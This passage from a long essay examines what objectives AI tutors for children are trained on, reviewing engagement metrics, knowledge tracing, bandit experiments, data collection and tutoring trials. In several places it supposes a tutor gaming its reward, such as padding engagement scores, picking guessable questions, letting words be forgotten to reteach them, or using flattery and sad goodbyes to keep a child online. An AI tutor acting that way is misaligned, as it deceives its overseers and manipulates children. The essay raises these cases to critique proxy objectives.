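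The low averages came mostly from weeks in which pupils did nothing, and a streak or a badge would hardly have helped a six-year-old who never logged in. When pupils in the second district did use the tutor, they averaged almost 26 minutes that week, close to the recommendation. But they used it in only about four weeks of a programme that lasted 21 to 30 weeks.

The other pupils worked in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. The helpers spent half of each session on conversation, leaving about 15 minutes for the tutor, yet their pupils used it more. They used it for about one more minute a week in the first district (a difference that could be chance) and 4.4 more in the second, and read 71% and 80% more stories. These percentages are large because the baseline was so low. Over the whole programme, the extra use added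 up to about 22 minutes in the first district and 98 in the second, and reading scores did not improve. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that this doesn't mean AI tutoring fails: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

Low use is also unevenly spread. Among pupils left to work alone, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. If a company judged its tutor only by how much its users learned, it would mainly be measuring children who needed the tutor less.

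### The Khanmigo trial

Schools can solve part of this problem by scheduling time for practice. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend that session on Khan Academy exercises. Khanmigo, an AI tutor, was one click away and set up to coach pupils without giving answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

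Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week, far more than pupils usually do when use is voluntary. Their mathematics scores rose by roughly 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move a pupil from the middle to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile. The average effect over both years was 0.062, on the edge of statistical significance. The first year's effect was 0.020, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and the second year's was 0.084.

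In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger figure, 0.14. This is the second year's effect, scaled up because many pupils had left the remedial sessions by then and the plain average includes them. The scaling is legitimate, but it assumes that pupils who left kept no benefit from the sessions they had attended, so 0.14 is too high if they kept any.

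The gains are about what Khan Academy practice seems to produce without an AI tutor. The trial had no group that practised on Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so this comparison relies on an earlier, non-randomised study of the same platform. The estimated benefit of an hour's practice was 0.007 standard deviations in the trial, compared with 0.005 on average in the earlier study and nearly 0.009 in that study's most efficient classrooms.

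One likely reason is that pupils rarely talked to the tutor. In the second year 96% of them sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days she practised. She sent one in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. The messages themselves were mostly thin:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
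| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement is what limits AI tutoring, and that schools will have to get pupils to use a tutor as well as giving them access. That seems right if it means that a tutor can't help a child who ignores it. But the trial gives little evidence that more chatting or more minutes would raise scores. Among pupils with access, each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a score about 0.015 standard deviations higher. Once the researchers controlled for skills mastered, neither the number of chats nor the minutes of practice helped predict scores. These are correlations, and minutes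 matter indirectly because mastering a skill takes time. Even so, a tutor rewarded for minutes would be rewarded whether or not the child mastered anything.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically when an exercise loaded, and the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that AI tutors might improve the more they can mirror a human tutor. That might well increase use, but some of the increase could come from children's emotional attachment to the tutor, which a company would have little reason to count as progress.

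### Cognitive engagement as a metric

A company can try to count only use that involves thinking, rather than all minutes or turns. Khan Academy's cognitive engagement metric is meant to do this. It is the primary metric for Tutor Me, a feature to which pupils bring their own homework problems. The metric draws on a theory called ICAP, which ranks what learners do as passive, active, constructive or interactive and predicts more learning at each step up. Explaining a step, drawing an inference or arguing a point through with the tutor ranks higher than asking for the answer, which is passive.

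A language model classifies pupils' messages. Compared with human experts, it wrongly counts 8% of passive cases as engaged and misses 17% of the engaged ones. Udeshi and colleagues correct their results for these errors, but the correction depends on the error rates staying the same, and a new version of the tutor might change them. For example, if the new version taught pupils to write "because" before every guess, the classifier might count more passive cases as engaged.

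The metric could also reward the wrong thing even if the classifier made no mistakes. A girl who works out 1/2 + 1/3 on paper and types 5/6 has shown almost no cognitive engagement in the chat, while one who discusses pizza slices for ten minutes has shown plenty. A tutor could raise its score by asking children to explain things they already understand. It could also give answers before children ask for them, since asking would count as passive. The reverse happened when Khanmigo began withholding more answers and cognitive engagement fell.

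The average also depends on which pupils use the tutor. Khan Academy's primary metrics improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because teachers weren't making anyone use the site and only the keen pupils remained. A tutor that drove away reluctant pupils would get the same boost. The metric also excludes the times when a pupil made a mistake and sent no message, which were common in Tennessee.

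### A reward for memory and for staying

*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (Zhai, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor whose reward for learning includes engagement. The tutor teaches English vocabulary by choosing which word a learner should study next, and the reward for each choice has two parts.

The first part is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the learner could already recall the word. Memory decays with a half-life *h*, so *p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* days. If a word has a half-life of two days and the learner last saw it four days ago, *p* is 0.25 and teaching it again earns 0.75. The second part is the increase in half-life that the review produces, multiplied by a weight, so reviewing a word the learner still remembers can also earn something.

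Engagement enters through the value of the future. Reinforcement learning, the method of training a system on rewards, normally multiplies future rewards by a fixed discount factor such as 0.99. Zhai and colleagues replace it with the predicted probability that the learner will carry on after this word:

value now = reward now + (probability of staying) × (expected value of what follows)

In an invented example, each hard word earns a reward of 0.6 and the learner has a 95% chance of continuing, while each easier word earns 0.3 and the learner has a 99% chance of continuing. If these numbers stay constant, the total value is the reward divided by the chance of leaving, which is 0.6/0.05 = 12 for hard words and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for easier ones. With a fixed discount of 0.99 for both, hard words would be worth 60 and easier ones 30. The tutor makes the course easier because a learner who quits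 learns nothing more from the course.

In simulation, 31.1% of learners completed a 28-day course with this tutor, compared with 11.2% under the best rival method, and the average exam score was 55.9%, compared with 22.4%. Removing the engagement term hurt performance more than removing any other part. The simulated learners were models fitted to the records of 33,700 people preparing for a graduate entrance examination. Nobody has yet shown that the tutor works with live learners, let alone children.

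Its reward still has gaps. The recall data come from learners' own reports of whether they remember a word, and the model assumes that anyone who studies a word has learned it. More seriously, the first part of the reward encourages relearning without penalising forgetting. Reteaching the two-day word after one day gives a reward of 0.29, while waiting four days gives 0.75, so a tutor could score well by repeatedly letting learners forget words and reteaching them. The second part counters this by rewarding stronger memories, and the simulated exam scores suggest that it worked here, though it might not with a different weight.

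Under the engagement term, the tutor also loses the same future reward whether a child stops because she is frustrated, because dinner is ready or because she has learned enough for today. This does limited harm in a system that can only choose the next word, but a conversational tutor with the same reward could use flattery, cliffhangers or a sad goodbye to keep her from leaving.

This reward is closer to lasting learning than cognitive engagement is, because it estimates what the learner will remember later. The advantage of cognitive engagement is that it comes from real children in real conversations. Both are better objectives than time on task, but neither should be the only one.

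### Goal, minimum or diagnostic

Engagement is a poor goal because no parent would want it maximised. Success can also reduce use, so rewarding a tutor for use would favour keeping pupils in sessions they no longer need. In a Tennessee study, pupils left remedial sessions when their scores rose far enough, and by the last term 40% of the pupils in the study were no longer scheduled to attend.

Time on task makes more sense as a minimum than as a goal. The reading trials show that a child can use a tutor too little for anything else about it to matter. The right minimum is uncertain. The figure of 30 minutes a week is the provider's own, and the figure of two problems a week for Goblins comes from comparing heavier users with lighter ones, who may have been less keen on mathematics. Above the minimum, extra minutes should not count in the tutor's favour.

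Adults are better placed than the tutor to make sure children reach the minimum. In Tennessee, the half-hour a week came from the school timetable, not from streaks. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a Stanford research brief, concludes that the effectiveness of AI-led tutoring depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the software. If a teacher sets aside the time, the company has less need to train the tutor to hold a child's attention.

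Above the minimum, developers should use engagement as a diagnostic and not train the tutor to raise it. Falling use is hard to interpret without checking what the child can do. If a child uses the tutor less and gets her fractions right on paper, it has probably done its job. If she still gets them wrong, someone should find out whether the tutor bores her, confuses her or won't open on the school's tablets.

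No amount of time with an AI companion is known to benefit a child, so there is no comparable case for setting a minimum. The companion's makers can still use the same log to notice when a child is using it at two in the morning.

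## Good data about the child as a goal

A usage log records how long a child spent on fractions, but not whether she can add them. To choose a suitable next question, a tutor needs an estimate of what she already knows, which has to come mostly from her answers. Good data about the child is closer to learning than minutes of use are, and should lead to better teaching. But a tutor rewarded for good data will favour the questions that reveal most about her, which are not always the ones that teach her most.

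### Questions that measure well

In the simplest model of a test, the Rasch model, each child has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty β on the same scale. The chance *p* of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

*p* = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

If a question's difficulty equals the child's ability, *p*, her chance of answering correctly, is 0.5. Her answer gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about her ability, and the estimate becomes more precise as the information from successive answers adds up. An answer gives 0.25 units at *p* = 0.5, 0.19 at 0.75 and only 0.09 at 0.9, because a predictable answer adds little. Ten questions at *p* = 0.5 therefore give about as much information as 13 at 0.75 or 28 at 0.9.

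A tutor rewarded for precise estimates of a child's ability would therefore keep her failing half the time. She wouldn't fail less often as she got better at fractions, because the tutor would follow each success with harder questions.

Making a test easier lengthens it only slightly at first. Eggen and Verschoor (2004), in *Optimal Testing With Easy or Difficult Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated pupils taking a test from a bank of 300 questions. Always choosing the most informative question took 22 questions to reach a given precision. Aiming for a 70% success rate took 25 questions, 80% took 30, and 90% took 37. The last figure understates how many questions a 90% success rate would require, because the bank ran short of easy questions and the simulated pupils got only about 75% right.

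The makers of Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic through games, deliberately gave up some of this precision. They had more reason than most to want it, because researchers originally built the system to collect data on how children's thinking develops, according to Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system*. But Hofman, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach*, call it "unacceptable and unethical" to have children fail half their practice questions. Math Garden's makers chose questions that each child had a 75% chance of getting right. Children can now also pick an easier setting, at 90%, or a harder one, at 60%.

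There is some evidence that easier questions kept children practising. *The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety* (2013) followed 207 children for six weeks, with three groups practising at different success rates and a control group. Children with a higher success rate attempted more problems and improved more at mathematics. Their anxiety about mathematics fell no further than anyone else's, so the benefit may have come simply from doing more sums. Harder practice could still produce more lasting learning, as Soderstrom and Bjork's review suggests it often does. Researchers would have to test what children remember to find out, since the formula for information has no bearing on the question.

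Math Garden recovered some of the lost information by timing the answers. Two children may both get an easy sum right, but the one who takes three seconds probably knows it better than the one who takes fifteen. On a question with a 20-second limit, a right answer after 8 seconds earns 12 coins, one for each second left, and a wrong answer after 5 seconds loses 15. This discourages fast guessing, and a child who has no idea can skip the question without losing any coins. But the scoring rule also puts children under time pressure. A child who draws a fraction bar to check her answer earns less than one who remembers it, although drawing the bar may be what she needs to do. Vermeiren and colleagues describe a newer scoring rule, but it still combines speed with accuracy.

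### Learning and help make the data messier

Adaptive tests usually assume that the child's ability stays the same throughout, which is reasonable for an exam but not for a lesson, which is meant to raise it. Eggen (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing Item Selection in Computerized Adaptive Learning Systems*, simulated pupils whose ability grew steadily over 40 questions. The estimates of their ability always lagged behind. The error shrank at first as answers came in, then grew as the pupils' ability rose further above the estimates. When pupils learned nothing, the error kept falling towards a minimum. A tutor rewarded only for accurate estimates would therefore have scored better with the pupils who learned nothing.

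Help causes a similar problem. MATHia, an American mathematics tutor with more than 500,000 pupils, counts an answer as correct only if the pupil gets it right on the first attempt without a hint (Stinar, Lee and colleagues, *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*). This is sensible, since a right answer after a hint might be due entirely to the hint. But if the tutor were rewarded for recording what children can do unaided, it would have an incentive to withhold hints from a stuck child until she had given an answer.

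A teacher would separate helping from testing. She can help freely during the lesson and then ask the child to solve one or two problems without help at the end. An AI tutor can do the same if its reward doesn't require every exchange to serve as a test.

### Confidence and knowledge

A tutor also has to decide when a child has practised a skill enough. Many do this by knowledge tracing, which means estimating from a child's answers the probability that she has learned the skill. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced the best-known version, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that the child either knows the skill or doesn't, and it uses four numbers:

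- **Prior:** the probability that she knew the skill at the start.
- **Slip (*s*):** the probability that she answers wrongly although she knows it.
- **Guess (*g*):** the probability that she answers correctly although she doesn't.
- **Learning rate (*t*):** the probability that she learns the skill at each question if she didn't already know it.

Write *P* for the current estimate. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, give the update in two steps. The tutor first revises *P* in the light of the answer, using Bayes' theorem:

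after a right answer: *P*′ = *P*(1 − *s*) / [*P*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *P*)*g*]

after a wrong answer: *P*′ = *Ps* / [*Ps* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *g*)]

It then allows for the chance that she learned something from the question:

new *P* = *P*′ + (1 − *P*′)*t*

When the estimate passes a threshold, usually 0.95, the tutor treats the skill as mastered and moves on.

Suppose the tutor starts with a prior of 0.4 that the nine-year-old can add unlike fractions, and uses a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. Her first right answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the allowance for learning brings it to 0.775. After three right answers it is about 0.99, and the tutor moves on to mixed numbers.

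But suppose the questions offered only two answers to choose from, so that the true guess rate was 0.5. Her right answers are then much weaker evidence:

| Right answers in a row | Tutor's estimate (guess rate 0.2) | Correct estimate (guess rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.859 |

The chance that she hasn't learned the skill is about 14%, not 1%. She should have needed two more correct answers before moving on.

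Her teacher might not notice the mistake from class results. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that the share of right answers the model predicts at each successive question depends on only three parameters, although the model has four. A lower prior can therefore offset a higher guess rate. With the same slip and learning rates, a prior of 0.4 with a guess rate of 0.2 predicts the same class averages as a prior of 0.16 with a guess rate of 0.4. Both predict that 48% of the class will get the first question right and 52.2% the second. But after three right answers, the first version gives an estimate of 0.99 and the second gives 0.80. Distinguishing the two requires sequences of right and wrong answers from enough individual children.

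The estimate becomes the objective if we turn the mastery rule into a reward function that gives the tutor one point whenever the estimate for a skill passes 0.95. A parent would rather reward each skill the child has actually learned, but nobody can observe learning directly. If the tutor assumes a guess rate of 0.2 for every question, it gains points fastest by asking questions that children can guess correctly more often than that. Training would make such questions more common, and the dashboard would show a class mastering fractions very quickly, even if the children had learned little.

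The two rewards differ even when every number in the model is right. If the girl's estimate is 0.9 for adding fractions and 0.3 for subtracting them, one more right answer on addition would raise the estimate past the threshold and earn the point, while one on subtraction would earn nothing yet. But she probably knows how to add fractions already, so an addition question has only a 1% chance of teaching her the skill (0.1 × 0.1), compared with 7% for a subtraction question (0.7 × 0.1). Rewarding the estimate therefore favours addition, while rewarding what she knows favours subtraction.

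Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated a tutor that used a single model fitted to all its pupils. Half the pupils learned slowly (a 5% chance of learning the skill at each question) and half quickly (30%). When the tutor declared mastery, 5.5% of the slow learners had not learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast ones. Pupils who had learned it answered about five unnecessary questions on average, which only raised the tutor's estimate of their knowledge. This was still far fairer than giving everyone the same number of questions, which would have taken about 46 unnecessary questions per pupil to get the gap that small.

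The results were much worse when pupils learned gradually, which the model doesn't allow for, instead of all at once. When the tutor declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting a question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting the model to gradual learning produced a slip rate of about 41%, which is the chance that a pupil who knows the skill still answers wrongly. The model could therefore give a near-certain estimate of mastery for children who were getting half their questions wrong.

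Changing the model can also change what the threshold means. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) point out in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* that newer tracing models, built on neural networks, predict whether the next answer will be right, while the Bayesian model estimates whether the child knows the skill. On records from American middle schools, a threshold of 0.80 let pupils advance in 89% of cases under the Bayesian model, but in only 11% under a neural one. A company that upgraded its model and kept its threshold could unintentionally hold back most of its pupils.

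Raising the threshold does not reliably protect weaker pupils either. Meng and colleagues found that stricter thresholds did not consistently narrow the gaps in later performance, and that pupils with stronger records could advance up to 3.26 times as often as those with weaker ones. They recommend choosing a threshold by its consequences, including how well pupils do afterwards, how much practice they need and how many advance at all. This approach still leaves out forgetting, because the standard Bayesian model assumes that pupils never lose a skill they have learned.

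### Trying lessons on today's child

A tutor may also lack data about its own lessons. Suppose its current lesson on fractions works for 60% of children, and the staff have written a new one that they think is equally likely to work for 80% or for 20%. The new lesson would work for 50% on average, so a tutor that considered only the child it was teaching would never use it. If 20 children try it, two fewer of them will learn fractions, on average. But if it turns out to be the better lesson, 200 more of the next 1,000 children will learn them.

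Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn how good they are) and exploitation (using the option that looks best so far). It arises within one child's lessons too. A tutor might try a number line with the girl today to find out whether she gets on better with pictures, and she could benefit from the answer tomorrow. The trade-off is harder when other children benefit. If a company adds up the gains to all its future pupils, and there are enough of them, the total will outweigh almost anything that happens to the 20.

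Algorithms called multi-armed bandits are designed to reduce the number of children who get the worse lesson during an experiment. With Thompson sampling, a common one, if the results so far give a lesson a 70% chance of being the best, about 70% of new children get it. More children then get the better lesson while the experiment is running, but fewer get the other one, so the staff learn less about it. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that using such algorithms naively takes many more participants to detect a real difference than assigning people evenly at random. It proposes a method in which experimenters must choose how much weight to give the participants' results relative to the length of the experiment.

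The algorithms generally assume that each option's effectiveness stays the same over time, but *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) notes that students behave differently as tests and deadlines approach. If two versions are equally good, favouring one helps nobody and weakens the evidence. This situation may be common; *Using Adaptive Experiments to Rapidly Help Students* (2022) describes an experiment in a real course that found no difference between its versions.

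Refusing to experiment would also harm children, because they would be stuck with whichever lesson the company wrote first. Medical researchers face the same problem, and many accept a trial only if experts are unsure which treatment is better, a condition known as equipoise. A tutor could similarly choose at random only between lessons that teachers consider equally promising. The new fractions lesson would not qualify until the staff had better reason to believe in it, perhaps from trying it with a few children while a teacher was there to correct any problems. This caution matters more for lessons than for the wording of reminder emails, because a child who misses fractions will struggle with ratios and algebra as well.

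An objective that rewards the tutor for reducing its own uncertainty would not account for such limits. It would push the tutor towards the strangest lessons because nobody knows how they would turn out. People should decide which lessons the tutor may try and then let it choose among them.

### Collecting more than a lesson needs

Besides a child's work on fractions, a tutor or companion could record her tone of voice, her face, what she writes about her friends and how long she hesitates before answering. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center distinguishes what children share intentionally from what systems infer from their behaviour, and warns of AI products becoming "engines of extraction" that gather data and attention mainly for the provider's benefit. Its essay doesn't measure how common this is. But companies have an incentive to collect such data because they can use it to train their next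 model or sell other products, whether or not collecting it helps the child.

A simple test is whether the data could change what the tutor does next. In a fractions lesson, whether a child can find a common denominator passes because it determines the next question, but her parents' divorce does not. Data about emotion is harder to judge. If she writes that she is stupid and hates school, the tutor can detect that something is wrong without a camera, and it should respond. A camera might detect frustration a minute earlier, in time for a hint. But it would also record everything else in the room and might mistake concentration for distress, and a child who knows that the tablet is recording her face may start to manage her expression instead of thinking about fractions.

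The test is also too lenient by itself, because an inventive company can find a use for almost any data. The company should have to show that the extra data improves children's learning enough to justify collecting it, and it shouldn't keep the data afterwards for other purposes. This seriously constrains companions, because without an equivalent of a fractions test, their makers could claim that any intimate detail helps the companion understand the child.

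Too little data also harms children, and may do the most harm to those the tutor already serves badly. Stinar and colleagues studied 8,549 MATHia pupils and compared the weakest readers with the rest. Bayesian knowledge tracing was equally accurate for both groups on average, but it was biased on some individual skills. When a pupil misreads a word problem, the tutor's data can look the same as when a pupil can't do the mathematics. A company that collected no data about reading could not have discovered this bias.

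The researchers estimated the pupils' reading ability with an existing model, though, rather than a reading test. The model uses how pupils handle the introductory exercises, including their errors and requests for hints, and the researchers classed the lowest quarter as "emerging readers". They admit that this could confuse children who are still learning English with children who struggle to read. The study therefore supports both collecting more data and being careful with it, because the researchers drew a sensitive conclusion about each child from ordinary clicks, and some of those conclusions were probably wrong. One compromise would be to use such estimates to check the tutor for bias and correct its questions, without adding a label to the child's record.

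Often the missing data is much less personal. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations, a tutor that moved pupils on after three right answers in a row left 10.3% of slow learners without the skill. Requiring five in a row cut that to 0.4%, but gave each pupil who had already learned the skill about five more unnecessary questions. Those questions take up the child's time, and a bored child may resent them, but they only gather data on how well the child knows fractions.

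## Test scores and learning that lasts

A tutor that estimates a child's knowledge from her answers relies on its own model of her. A test that somebody else sets and marks avoids this problem, and parents and schools already trust tests, so a company might reasonably make test scores the objective. Whether that works depends on how closely the scores match what people want the child to gain.

Suppose the nine-year-old scores 9 out of 10 on fractions on Tuesday. The score measures her performance that day, which may not reflect lasting learning, because she may have had hints and may forget the method by November. It also doesn't show whether the lessons made her keener to attempt hard mathematics or more convinced that she is stupid. Researchers have measured how much scores change when help is removed and when time passes, and how much of a child's later success test scores don't capture.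 The differences are sometimes large enough to change which of two teaching methods looks better.

### With help and without it

The best-known experiment on AI help took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared students who used one of two versions of an AI mathematics tutor with students who had no AI, nearly a thousand in all. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, the students practised, and then they took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

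The classes differed only in what students used during practice. Some used their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window with an instruction to act as a tutor. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but not the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score, alone (out of 100) |
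|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two tutors are the textbook classes' average plus each tutor's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, but students who had used GPT Base then scored 17% lower on the exam than students who never had AI. The percentages look large partly because the averages were low. The 17% drop is 5.4 marks out of 100.

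A company that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that GPT Base was much better than a textbook, when it led to worse exam results. GPT Tutor's guardrails largely removed that harm, but the company would have overrated it too, because it more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

The message students most often sent GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question repeatedly, it was right only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by misleading them. They compared problems the model often got wrong with problems it usually got right, and concluded that the main cause of the harm was students using it as a crutch. Students with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Adding students' ratings to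 the objective would therefore not have corrected the error.

The exam came straight after the practice, so this experiment shows the immediate effect of removing help but not how much students remember later. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. A more accurate tutor would mislead students less often, but copying its answers would also be more rewarding, so students would not necessarily do better on their own.

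Newer trials are somewhat more encouraging about tutors that withhold answers. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 Tennessee middle schoolers one class period on a practice site called NUMI in March 2026. All the pupils had videos, exercises and worked solutions. A random half also had an AI tutor that offered a hint about the first step and guided them through the solution after a mistake. The researchers also required some pupils, chosen at random, to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Among these pupils, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake.

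A week later, all the pupils took a short test. Among those who had needed three in a row, 40.2% of the AI group answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of the group without AI. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Among pupils who could move on freely, the AI tutor made almost no difference.

Some other trials have found larger effects. Oreopoulos and Low describe one at Harvard in which an AI physics tutor roughly doubled learning gains compared with an active-learning class, on a test straight after the lesson. Two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations in eleven Ghanaian schools. In a British trial, pupils did at least as well when a human tutor vetted AI-drafted messages as when the human wrote them. These trials involved different pupils, tutors and comparison groups, so we can't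 tell from them how much a typical AI tutor teaches, and a company can't tell from practice scores either.

### Choosing the next problem

Two members of the team behind the Turkish experiment also worked on a trial in Taiwan that varied the order of the problems. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which students from ten Taipei high schools learned Python programming for five months. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard in each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

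The algorithm describes a student by her starting level, the highest level she could reach in the module, and how fast she improves. Nobody can observe these directly, so it keeps a set of plausible descriptions and updates their probabilities after each problem. It then simulates many sequences of future problems, finds the one with the best predicted performance, and gives her the first problem in that sequence. After she solves it, the algorithm plans again.

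Whether she solved a problem on her first attempt would be poor evidence for these estimates. Beginners' programs rarely run the first time, often because of a missing bracket, so ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing would rate no student as having mastered anything. A language model instead estimates how many serious attempts she needed and how productive her conversation with the chatbot was. Asking what a line of code does counts as more productive than asking for the solution.

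The final exam was on paper, without devices or AI, and outside graders marked it. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 enrolled students and excludes those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or were not comparable for other reasons. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

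The algorithm was designed to raise its own prediction of how well a student would do, which is a proxy for learning, yet scores on an independent exam also rose. One likely reason is that it had few ways to raise the prediction without teaching. It could choose only a difficulty level, so it couldn't give away an answer or write a question that was easy to guess. Every student also had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module.

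Both groups solved nearly the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on them. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* puts the difference at about three minutes per problem, which meant about an hour of practice per module for the adaptive group and half an hour or less for the other. In Chung and colleagues' statistical analysis, time and number of attempts account for almost the whole benefit, though they do not claim that this is necessarily causal. The students may have spent more time because the problems suited them. Since the algorithm was not designed to increase time spent, the result does not support a tutor that keeps students at a problem by other means.

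Chung and colleagues suggest the gain is worth six to nine months of schooling. They divided the gain of 0.15 standard deviations by the 0.2 to 0.3 that pupils in strong school systems gain in a year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". It seems especially doubtful for beginners in a new programming language, who can improve much faster than pupils usually do in reading or mathematics. The students had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications. The trial still shows that a tutor can raise unaided scores at the end of a long course, when much of the material is no longer fresh. The students took no later test that could show how long the advantage lasted.

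### After a week or two months

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) followed learners for longer, but it studied 375 adults and their belief in popular myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Participants rated how true various myths seemed, from 0 to 100. In one group, each person then had a short conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the myth that person believed most strongly. A second group read a textbook-style passage about their strongest myth, and a third chatted with Claude about something unrelated.

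Immediately afterwards, belief was 9.8 points lower with the corrective conversation than with the textbook passage. The gap was 12.2 points after ten days and 8.1 after two months. The two-month gap was no longer statistically significant (p was about 0.10), and the researchers describe the two groups as having converged. But this doesn't show that the advantage had gone. The best estimate was still most of the original gap, and the data are compatible with anything from a 17-point advantage for the conversation to a 1-point advantage for the textbook.

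Both corrections lost some of their advantage over the unrelated chat, mainly because belief fell in the unrelated-chat group. Among people who completed every survey, belief after the corrective conversation rose by about 5 points from the first test to the last, while belief after the unrelated chat fell by about 10. The researchers had selected each person's highest-rated myth, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time. A follow-up without a comparison group would have missed this, and the unrelated chat would have seemed to teach people a little.

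Neither correction made people more sceptical of the other myths on the list, so the learning did not transfer. The unrelated chat taught people nothing about the myth, but they found it about as engaging as the corrective chat and more engaging than the textbook passage.

The NUMI experiment is a clearer case of a success that didn't last, because the researchers deliberately raised a measure and then checked the effect on learning. Pupils who needed three right answers in a row before moving on were 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three in a row on the first exercise than pupils who were free to move on (comparing only pupils without the AI tutor). They spent nearly seven more minutes on it and completed 4.6 more questions, but got only 1.2 more right. A week later, they did no better on the test than the other pupils.

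Pupils can get a streak of correct answers by persistence alone. A child with an even chance of getting each question right needs 14 questions on average to get three in a row, while a child with a 90% chance needs about four. Both eventually satisfy the rule, so a streak is weaker evidence of understanding when every pupil must keep answering until they get one.

Oreopoulos and colleagues can't tell how many pupils got through by luck and how many understood on the day but later forgot. Their test had only one question per exercise, so it could have missed a small benefit. Even ordinary practice raised success on the first exercise's question by only about 4 percentage points compared with a topic pupils had not practised. But if the streak had been a good measure of lasting learning, such a large increase should have had a visible effect on the test.

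### Early gains that reverse

So far, the early gains have shrunk or disappeared over time. A teaching method that produces higher scores than another at first sometimes produces lower scores later.

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West studied more than 10,000 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The Academy suits this question unusually well because it randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, and everyone taking a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams. Students must also take the follow-on courses in mathematics and science, so those who had a bad first professor are still measured later.

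In one study, the calculus professors who were best at raising grades in the introductory course had students who did worse, on average, in later, more advanced courses. Less experienced professors tended to be better at raising grades in the introductory course, and more experienced professors at raising grades in the later ones. The study can't establish why. Some professors may have taught closely to the exam, while others spent time on ideas that became useful only in the next course.

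Students also gave higher ratings to the professors who raised their current grades and lower ratings to those who helped them later. A company that judged its tutor by end-of-lesson scores and thumbs-up clicks might therefore not have two independent checks, because both could favour the same mistake. These were university students with human teachers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a nine-year-old with an AI tutor, but the same reversal is possible.

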